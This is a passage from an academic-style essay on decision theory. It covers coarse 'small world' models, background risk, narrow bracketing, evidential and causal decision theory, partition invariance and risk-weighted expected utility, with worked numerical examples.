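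An ignored risk can also make a bet more attractive. Many people turn down an even chance of winning \$11 or losing \$10. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the rest of a person's wealth is uncertain enough, accepting this bet makes them at least as likely to end up above any given level of wealth. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then accept. If the rest of their wealth is independent of the bet and follows a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve but has heavier tails, a standard deviation of \$200 is enough. The value of \$100,000 invested in an American stock index fund has a standard deviation of about \$1,000 over one day.

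This is consistent with the claim that an agent with constant absolute risk aversion can ignore independent risks. If she is averse enough to refuse the \$11 bet on its own, she will assign an expected utility of minus infinity to a background risk of this kind, with or without the bet. Grant and Quiggin avoid the problem by assuming finitely many states.

The second condition can fail even if the first holds. Suppose an agent with utility $u(c)=1-e^{-0.1c}$, who has constant absolute risk aversion, is offered the same even chance of gaining 8 or losing 4. She has ignored another risk, which gives her an even chance of gaining or losing 5. Her expected utility depends on how this risk is related to the bet.

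| Ignored risk | Accept the bet | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0 |
| Independent of the bet | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| Gains 5 when the bet wins | −0.37 | −0.13 |
| Loses 5 when the bet wins | 0.18 | −0.13 |

An independent risk makes her worse off but doesn't change her choice. If the ignored risk moves with the bet, she should refuse, because accepting would leave her either gaining 13 or losing 9. If it moves against the bet, accepting guarantees her a gain of at least 1. She should then accept even some bets that look bad on their own, such as an even chance of gaining 6 or losing 5. Flood insurance is a bet of this kind. It usually loses money on average, so it looks like a poor purchase in a small world that includes the premium and the payout but not the damage to the house.

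In *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, Bordley and Hazen (1992) account for such correlations by changing the decision rule within the small world. They argue that if the lotteries in different small worlds aren't independent, an agent who satisfies Savage's axioms overall should use a nonlinear utility model in each one instead of maximising expected utility. Special cases of this model include ones that give weight to disappointment or to the variance of the outcome. Someone who departs from expected utility in a small world therefore isn't necessarily irrational, since she may be responding to a correlation that the small-world model omits.

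### Making decisions one at a time

Grant and Quiggin show that their conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones might be too. For choices about money, the conditions can't be weakened much. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) gave people two decisions on the same sheet of paper, adapted from an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The first was between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of gaining £10. The second was between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. At these small stakes, 28% of participants chose the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second.

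Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is 10p better in every case. The gamble in the second decision is the same as the one in the first, with £10 subtracted from each outcome. The participants gave up 10p of average winnings to avoid the gamble in the first decision, then took it in the second, where they could have avoided it without lowering their average result. When Rabin and Weizsäcker listed the four combinations instead of presenting two separate decisions, nobody in the laboratory chose the worse combination.

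The same problem arises for anyone who makes decisions separately and whose aversion to a gamble changes when every payoff in it rises or falls by the same amount. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that such a person will choose a dominated combination in some pair of independent decisions, meaning one that is unambiguously worse than another available combination. Among agents who maximise expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion (including risk-neutral agents) avoid this. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) widens this class slightly by dropping the assumption of expected utility. In its example, one bank employee chooses futures contracts and another chooses insurance for the building. To guarantee that their combined choices are never dominated, both must value each gamble by the same weighted average of the sure amounts that agents with constant absolute risk aversion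 would accept in its place.

All of this assumes that the decisions are independent. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, consider a person who sorts her sources of income into groups, works out what sure amount each group is worth to her, and adds up those amounts. If the sources may be correlated, she can be certain of avoiding dominated choices only if her preferences are the same as they would be with every source in a single group.

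People can make mistakes by considering decisions separately even when there is no risk. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) paid online workers to decode sequences of letters and asked how much extra pay they would need to do 30 sequences instead of 15. The workers wanted \$2.88 on average when the choice showed the totals. When it described the first 15 as required work and the other 15 as an optional extra, they wanted only \$2.07, although the total work and pay were the same. The extra sequences are more tiring after the first 15, so the pay workers should want for them depends on work that the second description left out of the choice. The workers only had to add 15 and 15 to find the total, so the difficulty of the calculation can't explain the mistake.

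Calculation is an obstacle in larger problems. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara 2021) studies agents who choose many things at once, such as an investor with dozens of assets. If the investor cares only about total income, under standard conjectures in computer science no algorithm can maximise her expected utility in a reasonable time unless she is neutral about risk. Risk neutrality is the case $k=0$, where she can consider each asset separately. For many other objectives, Camara shows that a fast method can still guarantee a fixed fraction of the best attainable payoff, such as half, but only if its choices violate the axioms of expected utility. An agent who can't consider everything together may therefore have to settle for approximately optimal choices.

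### Approximate agreement

A coarse model doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. Let $V(a)$ be the expected utility of act $a$ in the grand world and $\hat V(a)$ the value that the coarse model assigns to it. Suppose the model is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ about any available act. Let $\hat a$ be the act with the highest value in the coarse model and $a^*$ the act that is really best. Then

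$$V(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat V(\hat a)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat V(a^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ V(a^*)-2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $\hat a$ scores at least as high as $a^*$ in the coarse model. The agent therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ by relying on the coarse model for this decision. The loss can reach $2\varepsilon$. For example, if two acts are worth 10 and 8 and the model assigns 9 to both, its error is 1 for each, but an agent who picks the worse act loses 2. But if one act scores more than $2\varepsilon$ above every other act in the model, that act really is the best.

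An error that is the same for every act doesn't change how the acts rank. In the example with logarithmic utility, the small world overvalued accepting the bet by 0.316 and refusing it by 0.144. Subtracting 0.230 from both values leaves accepting overvalued by 0.086 and refusing undervalued by 0.086. The agent's loss is then at most about 0.17, and its actual loss was 0.13.

The bound requires the error to be small for every available act, so a small average error is not enough. Suppose the agent can choose among a thousand acts. The model's estimates are exact for 999 of them, and the best of these is worth 10. The last act is to sell insurance against a disaster that the model omits. Its estimated value is 11, but its true value is −100. The average error is only about 0.11, but the agent picks this act and does 110 worse than it could have. An agent that picks the act with the highest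 estimate tends to select acts that its model overvalues, and more options give it more chances to find one.

The proof only requires that the model overvalues the chosen act by at most $\varepsilon$ and undervalues the best one by at most $\varepsilon$. But the agent doesn't know which act is really best, or which one it will choose until it has compared them all. To be sure of the bound in advance, it needs a limit on the model's error for every act, including acts that nobody has tried and the model's builder never considered.

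### Whether an agent can know that the conditions hold

An agent can check some of this for factors it can name. Ralph Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) gives a procedure for testing whether a person's utility has the multiplicative or additive form. Each question concerns either trade-offs between two attributes or lotteries over one, so people can reasonably be expected to answer. Keeney applied the procedure to a six-attribute problem about developing Mexico City's airport. However, it provides no information about attributes that nobody listed.

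An agent may also have more general knowledge. If she knows that she has constant absolute risk aversion and that everything she has left out will only add to or subtract from her money, she doesn't need to list those things to know that the first condition holds. The second condition is harder to establish this way because it concerns how events in the world are related. If she has never thought of floods, she can't judge whether they are independent of the bet she is considering.

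Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". An observer who knows of possibilities the agent has omitted can check for her whether the conditions hold. If they do, telling her about those possibilities won't change her choice and will only give her more to work out. If they don't, telling her may help.

Without such an observer, the agent has to reason about possibilities that she can't describe. Grant and Quiggin (2013) show in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* that, in the standard logic of belief and awareness, she can't even believe that there are propositions she is unaware of. They argue that she can still have inductive support for this idea, because she has made discoveries before and can see that other people overlook things. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), they interpret the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb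 for people who may face unfavourable surprises.

This gives her a reason to doubt her small world, but she still doesn't know which way to correct it. Refusing bets whenever the small world might be missing something would have served the agent with logarithmic utility well, but it would be a mistake for a person with uncertain savings who is offered the \$11 bet, or for a homeowner who is offered flood insurance before having thought of floods.

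## When an act changes what a coarse outcome is worth

So far, the agent's acts have had no effect on the events in its model. Jones's choice of lottery ticket doesn't affect whether he gets his holiday, and buying flood insurance neither causes nor prevents a flood. But people often act to make an event more likely. A coarse model must then correctly represent both how likely each act makes each coarse outcome and what that outcome will be worth if the act brings it about.

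### The student who doesn't study

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study.

Suppose, for illustration, that passing is worth 10 to him and that the effort of studying costs him 2.

| Act | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
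| Study | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

Not studying is better by 2 in both columns, so it has the higher expected utility whenever he uses the same probability of passing for both acts. Using the same probability is a mistake, because studying makes him more likely to pass. If his probability of passing is 0.9 when he studies and 0.4 when he doesn't, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 2 = 7, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

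Savage's states describe things the agent can't control, so "pass" and "fail" can't be states in this decision. People can easily overlook this because they naturally divide the possibilities by the results they care about.

### Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey removed this restriction in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, such as "I study", "I pass" and "I study and pass". The agent has a probability for each proposition, including those about its own acts, and a desirability, written des. It prefers one proposition to another if it would rather learn that the first is true. The desirability of an act $A$ is

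$$\mathrm{des}(A)=\sum_X P(X\mid A)\,\mathrm{des}(A\text{ and }X)$$

where the propositions $X$ form a partition. This is the calculation that gave 7 and 4 for the student.

The formula gives the same answer for every partition. To see why, start from Jeffrey's basic assumption about desirability. If $Y$ and $Z$ can't both be true, the desirability of "$Y$ or $Z$" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

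$$\mathrm{des}(Y\text{ or }Z)=\frac{P(Y)\,\mathrm{des}(Y)+P(Z)\,\mathrm{des}(Z)}{P(Y)+P(Z)}$$

Now take any act $A$ and any proposition $X$. There are two ways for $A$ to be true: with $X$ or without it. Put "$A$ and $X$" for $Y$ and "$A$ and not $X$" for $Z$. The denominator is then $P(A)$, and dividing by it turns the weights into conditional probabilities:

$$\mathrm{des}(A)=P(X\mid A)\,\mathrm{des}(A\text{ and }X)+P(\text{not }X\mid A)\,\mathrm{des}(A\text{ and not }X)$$

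This holds for any $X$. Splitting "$A$ and $X$" again in the same way gives a finer partition, and the total is still $\mathrm{des}(A)$.

For example, suppose the exam is equally likely to be easy or hard. If the student studies, he is certain to pass an easy exam and has a 0.8 chance of passing a hard one. If he doesn't study, his chances are 0.7 and 0.1. Studying is worth 10 − 2 = 8 if the exam is easy and 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 if it is hard. The average is 7, the same as when we divided the possibilities by result instead of by difficulty.

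In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) calls this property partition invariance and considers it essential. He points out that Savage's formula is sure to be correct only for grand-world decisions, where the act and the state together determine everything the agent cares about. People rarely face such decisions, so he concludes that only a partition-invariant theory can apply to the small-world decisions they do face.

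Jeffrey's theory doesn't require a most detailed level of description. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains that the version Jeffrey developed with Ethan Bolker allows every possible proposition to be divided further. The agent also doesn't have to rank combinations that it considers impossible. The car buyer can distinguish "a convertible in a warm summer" from "a convertible in a cold summer" without having to say how much she would like a warm-summer convertible in a cold summer.

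The theory has a cost, however. If there is a limit to how good or bad things can be, the agent's preferences don't fix its probabilities. Take a gamble with an even chance of an outcome worth 1 or an outcome worth −1. The gamble is worth 0. It would also be worth 0 if the good outcome had a probability of 3/4 and the bad one were worth −3. Bolker proved that one can change all the agent's probabilities and desirabilities together in this way without changing any of its preferences. For a suitable constant $c$, and with desirabilities measured from a zero at "whatever happens", the new probability of each proposition is

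$$P_c(X)=P(X)\,\big(1+c\,\mathrm{des}(X)\big)$$

In the example, $c$ is 1/2. The new probability combines how likely $X$ is with how good it is, much like the probability an observer inferred from the car buyer's bets. An observer who accepts Jeffrey's theory therefore can't tell from preferences alone whether a small world has the right probabilities. Joyce would settle the matter by also asking the agent which propositions it is more confident in. He thinks theories such as Savage's obtain a unique probability only by making implausible assumptions about what the agent can compare.

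### When an act is only a sign

Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of $X$ given $A$, which reflects everything that $A$ is evidence for, including things it doesn't cause. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern imagines a world in which smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Smokers there get cancer more often only because a gene disposes people both to smoke and to develop the disease.

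Suppose a woman in this world would enjoy smoking, which is worth 1 to her, while cancer is worth −10. She thinks she is as likely to smoke as not. She has the gene with probability 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she abstains. The gene gives her an even chance of cancer, and she can't get cancer without it, so her probability of cancer is 0.4 if she smokes and 0.1 if she abstains. By Jeffrey's formula, smoking is worth 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3 and abstaining is worth −0.1 × 10 = −1, so she should abstain, although abstaining wouldn't protect her from cancer.

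Philosophers who reject this advice have developed causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Lewis, in *Causal decision theory*, an article from 1981, praises Jeffrey's theory as simple, elegant and powerful, but notes that it never mentions causal relations. He puts them into the partition. A dependency hypothesis, in his terminology, specifies in full detail which of the things that matter to the agent its present acts would affect, and how. If the propositions $K$ are the dependency hypotheses, the value of an act is

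$$U(A)=\sum_K P(K)\,\mathrm{des}(A\text{ and }K)$$

The agent now weights each hypothesis by its probability before the agent treats its own choice as evidence. For the student, the hypotheses might be that he would pass whether or not he studied (0.4), that he would pass only if he studied (0.5) and that he would fail either way (0.1). Studying is worth 8 under the first two and −2 under the last, for a weighted average of 7. Not studying is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the other two, for a weighted average of 4.

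Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, separates what the agent can influence from what it can't. Each $K$ is now a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence, and each $C$ describes factors that it can influence:

$$U(A)=\sum_K P(K)\sum_C P(C\mid K\text{ and }A)\,\mathrm{des}(C\text{ and }K\text{ and }A)$$

$K$ could be the difficulty of the exam and $C$ the result, which again gives 7 for studying and 4 for not studying. Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the two theories agree if each hypothesis, combined with an act, fixes the objective chances and the agent's probabilities match those chances.

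Both formulas require a suitable partition. If the student uses "pass" and "fail" in place of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, he repeats his original mistake. Lewis gave a more extreme example, which groups together all equally good possibilities. Within each group, every act has the same value, and the probabilities of the groups don't depend on the act, so every act gets the same total.

Some coarser partitions still give each act its correct causal value. Suppose each coarse cell $G$ groups several dependency hypotheses $K$. Then $\mathrm{des}(A\text{ and }G)$ weights each hypothesis by $P(K\mid A\text{ and }G)$, whereas the full formula would use $P(K\mid G)$. The coarse model gives the correct values if these weights are equal for every hypothesis and act, which means that, given the cell, the agent's choice is not evidence about which hypothesis in it is true.

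The woman's model fails this condition if it leaves out the gene. If she divides the possibilities into "gene" and "no gene", each with a probability of 0.5, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 1 = −1.5 and abstaining is worth 0.5 × (−5) = −2.5, so she should smoke. If she leaves the gene out and puts everything in a single cell, Lewis's formula reduces to Jeffrey's, which causal decision theory was supposed to replace, and favours abstaining again.

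### Joyce's objection and his alternative

James Joyce objected in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) that Lewis's formula doesn't apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life. A maximally specific hypothesis about everything that depends on one's choice is too detailed for anyone to entertain, let alone assign a probability to. So people have to use coarser hypotheses, and Lewis's formula may give the wrong answer for those.

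Joyce's alternative is to change the probabilities and let the agent use any partition. The agent supposes that it performs $A$ and works out what would then happen. To do this, it takes each possibility in which it doesn't perform $A$ and moves its probability to the nearest possibilities in which it does, using its beliefs about causes to decide which are nearest. This operation is called imaging. If $P^A$ stands for the resulting probabilities and $w$ for a complete description of the world, then

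$$U(A)=\sum_E P^A(E)\,U(A\text{ and }E),\qquad U(A\text{ and }E)=\sum_w P^A(w\mid E)\,\mathrm{des}(w)$$

for any partition into events $E$. Multiplying $P^A(E)$ by $P^A(w\mid E)$ gives $P^A(w)$ for each world in $E$, so the sum over all the events is the same however one divides them.

Smoking doesn't affect the woman's genes, so when she supposes that she smokes, her probability of having the gene stays at 0.5, and her probability of cancer is 0.25. If she divides the possibilities by whether she gets cancer, smoking is worth 0.25 × (−9) + 0.75 × 1 = −1.5. She gets the same value if she divides them by whether she has the gene.

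In Joyce's view, evidential and causal decision theory are two readings of the same equation. Both evaluate an act on the supposition that the agent performs it. Jeffrey's evidential version treats the act as something the agent learns, while Joyce's causal version treats it as something the agent brings about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another way to make a causal theory partition-invariant, due to Jordan Howard Sobel. It works even if the student uses only "pass" and "fail" as outcomes. He has to ask what studying would be worth given that he is in fact going to fail, allowing for the possibility that he will fail only because he won't study. Suppose he is as likely to study as not, whichever dependency hypothesis is true. He will then fail with probability 0.35. Of this, 0.25 comes from cases in which studying would have let him pass and been worth 8, and 0.10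 from cases in which he would have failed anyway and studying would have been worth −2. The failures therefore contribute 0.25 × 8 − 0.10 × 2 = 1.8 to the value of studying, and the passes contribute 0.65 × 8 = 5.2, which gives the correct total of 7.

These repairs let the agent choose its partition freely, but it still needs the right values for the cells. With a single cell, the value of smoking in Joyce's formula is −1.5, not −3, and the woman has to know that the link between smoking and cancer isn't causal to get −1.5. She can leave the gene out of the list of events only if she has already accounted for it in her estimates.

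### Stern's causal models

Reuben Stern defends Lewis's formula against Joyce's objection. In *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), he replaces Lewis's maximally specific hypotheses with causal models. A causal model consists of a few variables, arrows showing which variables influence which, and the objective chances of their values. The agent divides its probability among the models it thinks might be true and averages each act's value over them.

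A causal model can leave out a lot, but it has to include every common cause of two or more of its variables. A model of smoking and cancer must therefore include the gene. If the gene causes cancer by changing what people like to eat, the model needn't mention food. Leaving out such details makes the hypotheses much easier for a person to consider than Lewis's, but it doesn't help someone who has never thought of the gene.

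Stern also treats a choice as an intervention, meaning a cause that sets the value of a variable independently of its usual causes. If the woman's decision to smoke is an intervention, it isn't evidence that she has the gene. Some philosophers have suggested that a causal theory needs only Jeffrey's formula with interventions as the acts. Stern replies that this can fail if the agent is uncertain about the chances.

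Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, illustrates the problem with an agent that considers two hypotheses equally likely. On one, the agent's chance of intervening and its chance of a bad outcome, for example cancer, are both 0.9. On the other, both chances are 0.1. The intervention and the outcome are independent on each hypothesis. But an agent that learns it has intervened should become 90% confident in the hypothesis with the higher chances, so its probability for cancer rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Under Jeffrey's formula, this rise lowers the value of intervening, even though the intervention has no effect on cancer. Stern avoids the problem by keeping the weights of the two hypotheses at 0.5 whatever the agent does.

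Schwarz accepts causal models as dependency hypotheses but thinks interventions are then unnecessary. If the woman has the gene in one model and lacks it in another, and the weights of the models don't depend on her choice, then her choice can't count as evidence about the gene. Interventions may also be unavailable. If an agent's character and circumstances fully determine its choice, nothing can set the choice independently of them, but the agent still has a decision to make. Schwarz concludes that Stern's theory without interventions is basically the theory of Lewis and Skyrms. This seems right, and it doesn't weaken Stern's reply to Joyce, which depends on the causal models being simple enough for people to use.

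### The certified roof

Partition invariance doesn't justify giving each coarse outcome a fixed utility. Suppose a homeowner wants an inspector to certify her roof as sound. A certified roof is worth 10 to her if it is sound and −5 if it isn't, since she will stop watching for leaks. Having no certificate is worth 0. She can pay for a careful repair or for a cosmetic one that hides the damage.

| | Careful repair | Cosmetic repair |
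|---|---|---|
| Chance of a certificate | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Share of certified roofs that are sound | 90% | 20% |
| Worth of a certificate after this repair | 8.5 | −2 |
| True value of the repair | 5.95 | −1.9 |
| Value if a certificate always counts as 8.5 | 5.95 | 8.08 |

After a careful repair, a certificate is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. If the homeowner uses this as the utility of a certificate in general, she will choose the cosmetic repair, because it is more likely to get her one. She will then be 7.85 worse off than with the careful repair.

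Jeffrey's formula avoids this mistake even with the coarse partition into "certificate" and "no certificate". It multiplies the chance of a certificate by $\mathrm{des}(A\text{ and }X)$, the desirability of the repair together with a certificate, which is −2 for the cosmetic repair and 8.5 for the other. A finer partition gives the same totals. For the cosmetic repair, the chance of a sound certified roof is 0.19 and the chance of an unsound one is 0.76, so its value is 0.19 × 10 − 0.76 × 5 = −1.9. The mistake comes from replacing $\mathrm{des}(A\text{ and }X)$ with a number $u(X)$ that doesn't depend on the act.

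Some statements of decision theory attach utility to outcomes alone. Robert Stalnaker's proposal for a causal theory, in *Letter to David Lewis* (1972), multiplies the probability that an outcome would follow from the act by the outcome's utility. This is harmless if outcomes are detailed enough, and Gallow explicitly assumes that each outcome settles everything the agent cares about. In the example, "a certificate and a sound roof" meets this standard, but "a certificate" doesn't.

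If the homeowner can also leave the roof alone, which gets her no certificate and is worth 0, no fixed utility for a certificate ranks her three options correctly. The correct order, from best to worst, is careful repair, no repair, cosmetic repair. Any positive utility puts the cosmetic repair first, because it offers the best chance of a certificate. Any negative utility puts no repair first, and a utility of 0 makes all three equal.

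Averaging over the two repairs doesn't help either. If the homeowner thinks she is equally likely to choose either repair, Jeffrey's theory gives the proposition "I get a certificate" a desirability of (0.5 × 5.95 − 0.5 × 1.9)/0.825, or about 2.45. This correctly measures how welcome the news of a certificate would be before she knows which repair she will choose. But if she uses it to compare the repairs, the careful one scores 1.72 and the cosmetic one 2.33. The certificate is good news partly because it might follow a careful repair, and that possibility is ruled out when she evaluates the cosmetic one.

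Causal decision theory doesn't solve this problem. The repair causally affects both the roof's condition and the chance of a certificate, so evidential and causal theories assign the repair the same value. A causal model containing only the repair and the certificate could satisfy Stern's requirement to include every common cause, because the roof's soundness needn't be a common cause of both. The model would give the right chances of a certificate, 0.7 and 0.95, but the homeowner would still go wrong if she gave the certificate a fixed utility, because the repair changes what the certificate is worth.

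Savage's test for a faithful small world wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it allows a prize's worth to vary with the state but not with the act that delivers it.

### When a fixed utility is safe

If $\mathrm{des}(A\text{ and }X)$ is the same for every act, the agent can call it $u(X)$ and use

$$\mathrm{des}(A)=\sum_X P(X\mid A)\,u(X)$$

If an act changes the value of a coarse outcome, a fixed utility will give every act its correct value only if the errors for different outcomes happen to cancel. But when an act changes the value of every outcome by the same amount, the agent can count that change separately. Studying lowers the value of passing and the value of failing by 2 points each, so the student can give passing a fixed utility of 10 and subtract 2 from the total for studying. He couldn't do this if studying also made a pass more valuable, for example because he would remember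 the material afterwards. The difference in value between passing and failing would then depend on whether he had studied.

The homeowner can meet the requirement in several ways. She can split "certificate" into "certificate and sound roof" and "certificate and unsound roof", which are worth 10 and −5 after either repair. She can also keep the coarse outcome and record a separate worth for it after each repair, though this gets harder as the number of possible acts grows. Or she can find a better inspector. If 90% of certified roofs were sound after either repair, a certificate would always be worth 8.5. She wouldn't need to know anything else about the roof, because once it was certified, the choice of repair wouldn't affect the probability that it was sound.

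The figure of 8.5 could have come from good evidence. If every owner in the past had paid for a careful repair, records would correctly show that 90% of certified roofs were sound. The figure becomes wrong once a builder offers the cosmetic repair, and anyone who still relies on the figure will prefer that repair because it gets more certificates. An AI agent whose objective gives a fixed value to passing an inspection could go wrong in the same way. More records of careful repairs would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show what a certificate is worth after a cosmetic repair.

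## Decision rules that refinement upsets

If certified roofs were equally sound after either repair, the homeowner could value every certificate at 8.5. This works because she maximises expected utility. Under some other decision rules, the value of a coarse outcome also depends on what else the agent might have got, so describing the same possibilities in more detail can change which act ranks highest.

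### Replacing a gamble with its value

Suppose an act gives the agent prize X if a fair coin lands heads and 4 units of utility if it lands tails. A second fair coin determines whether X gives 10 units or 0. The expected utility of X is 5, so the expected utility of the act is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5. The agent can also list the final outcomes, which are 10 and 0 with a probability of 1/4 each and 4 with a probability of 1/2, and their weighted average is again 4.5. Because expected utility is a weighted average, the agent gets the same result by averaging over the second coin first or over both coins at once.

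Replacing X with 5 relies on the independence axiom, a close relative of Savage's P2. Under this axiom, if two gambles differ only in one prize, the agent must prefer the gamble with the better prize, and must be indifferent if it likes the two prizes equally. An agent that likes X as much as a sure 5 can therefore swap one for the other inside any larger gamble. Without the axiom, it may still care which one the larger gamble contains.

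Many people's choices violate the axiom. Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. Most people prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of \$1 million removed from both options, so the axiom requires anyone who prefers the certain \$1 million to prefer the 11% chance of \$1 million too.

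### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such preferences as rational in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, puts an act's possible utilities in order from the worst, $u_1$, to the best, $u_n$. The agent starts with $u_1$, which it is sure to get at least. It then adds each step up to a better outcome, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well:

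$$REU=u_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(u\ge u_i)\big)\,(u_i-u_{i-1})$$

The function $r$ rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If $r(p)=p$, the rule is expected utility. Buchak's usual example is $r(p)=p^2$, which makes the agent cautious because a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%. Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that John Quiggin proposed the same formula in 1982. Quiggin meant it to describe how people choose, while Buchak means it to say how they may rationally choose.

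If \$0, \$1 million and \$5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the rule with $r(p)=p^2$ assigns a value of 1 to Allais's certain million and 0.9901 to the gamble. In the second choice, it assigns 0.02 to the chance of \$5 million and 0.0121 to the chance of \$1 million. These values match the preferences most people report in both choices.

Now apply the same rule to X. On its own, X is worth (1/2)² × 10 = 2.5. If the agent treats X as a settled outcome worth 2.5, the act that gives X on heads and 4 on tails is worth

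$$2.5+\left(\tfrac12\right)^2(4-2.5)=2.875$$

From the final outcomes, which are 0, 4 and 10, it is worth

$$0+\left(\tfrac34\right)^2\times4+\left(\tfrac14\right)^2\times(10-4)=2.625$$

If the agent is instead offered a sure 2.75, it turns the offer down in the small world, where X is a single outcome, but should accept it in the grand world. The agent has the right probabilities, the coins are independent, and no act changes what X pays.

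No other fixed value for X would solve the problem, because the value that gives the right total depends on what the agent gets on tails.

| Outcome on tails | Value of the act from final outcomes | Value of X that gives this total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.625 | 2.17 |
| 12 | 6.125 | 4.17 |

The rule gives the most weight to the worst results. If tails pays 12, both of X's possible results are among the worst the agent can get, so even the 10 gets a large weight. If tails pays 0, the 10 is the best possible result and gets a weight of only 1/16.

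If the coin is fair, X has a fixed value of 4.17 whenever tails pays 10 or more, and of 2.5 whenever tails pays 0 or less. Its value varies only when tails pays an amount between X's two possible results. An agent could use this to simplify some decisions, but it would have to know the best and worst possible results of each coarse outcome.

Lumping outcomes together can also make an act look worse. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) consider a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. It is worth 5/9, but only 4/9 if the agent first merges the 0 and the 1 into a single outcome with its own risk-weighted value, 1/4. An agent therefore can't correct for coarseness by lowering the value of every act.

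Thoma and Weisberg apply the point to Allais's choices. A million dollars isn't a final outcome, since its owner may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. So they replace each sum with a bell curve of possible lifetime utilities, centred on 0, 1 or 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $r(p)=p^2$, the "certain" million is now worth about 0.887 and the gamble about 0.900, so the agent takes the gamble. In the second choice it still prefers the chance of \$5 million. Someone who maximises expected utility would make the same two choices, so the rule no longer yields the preferences that motivated it.

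Making the agent more cautious doesn't help. When Thoma and Weisberg raised the exponent in $r$, the preference in the second choice reversed before the agent went back to preferring the certain million. A standard deviation of 0.1 restores the usual preferences for exponents between about 2.05 and 2.9, but the agent would then have to believe that the chance of misfortune cancelling out the million is less than 1 in 10²³.

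### The reply that only final outcomes count

Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, agrees that her rule gives wrong answers when an agent applies it to prizes like X. She calls them sub-gambles and holds that they have no fixed utility. The rule applies to final outcomes, which the agent values for their own sake. Following it requires more facts than maximising expected utility does, and she considers this "a positive feature" because those facts are what ultimately matters in the decision. On this view there is no inconsistency about X, because the value of 2.625 is correct and 2.875 is a miscalculation.

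The first of her two answers about Allais is to change the curves. She lowers the utility of \$5 million to 1.3 and skews the distributions, so that the million usually turns out well but has a small chance of turning out badly. This restores the usual preferences with what she describes as a variance of up to 0.17, but 0.17 is the scale parameter of the skewed curve. The curve's standard deviation is only about 0.106, hardly more than the 0.1 she was trying to avoid.

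Buchak's second answer is better. People who consider Allais's choices may treat them as a thought experiment in which the money stands for something they value for its own sake. If so, their reasoning about safety is sound and the rule describes it. If they are thinking about money in an uncertain life, they are misapplying that reasoning. She adds that people show the same pattern when the prizes are states of health, which are closer to final outcomes. This answer defends the rule as an account of one kind of reasoning, but it gives no guidance on choices about actual money.

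The reply has a drawback for an agent that never sees final outcomes, and Savage suspected that perhaps nothing in practice comes close to a final outcome. Jones could summarise everything the convertible might bring him in a single number, 8. But under Buchak's rule, he needs the probability of each level of utility that the car might lead to, though not what produces those levels, and he needs the same for every other prize. An agent that records X as "an even chance of 10 or 0" instead of as 2.5 can calculate 2.625 correctly.

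But this only works if the 10 and the 0 are final. Suppose the 10 turns out to be an even chance of 40 or 0, which the rule also values at 10. The act then has a 3/8 chance of 0, a 1/2 chance of 4 and a 1/8 chance of 40, and its value falls from 2.625 to 2.125. Each further refinement can change the value again, even though every number the agent replaced was the correct value of the gamble it stood for.

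The agent might instead choose where to stop. Thoma and Weisberg discuss the philosopher Edward McClennen's suggestion that an outcome is final wherever the agent sets its horizon. They object that the agent's choices would then depend on how it framed them, and that a person who ignores the interest on a million dollars in one decision will care about it in another. The same agent would turn down the sure 2.75 if it stopped at X but accept it if it looked one step further.

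### Equal weights for unknown states

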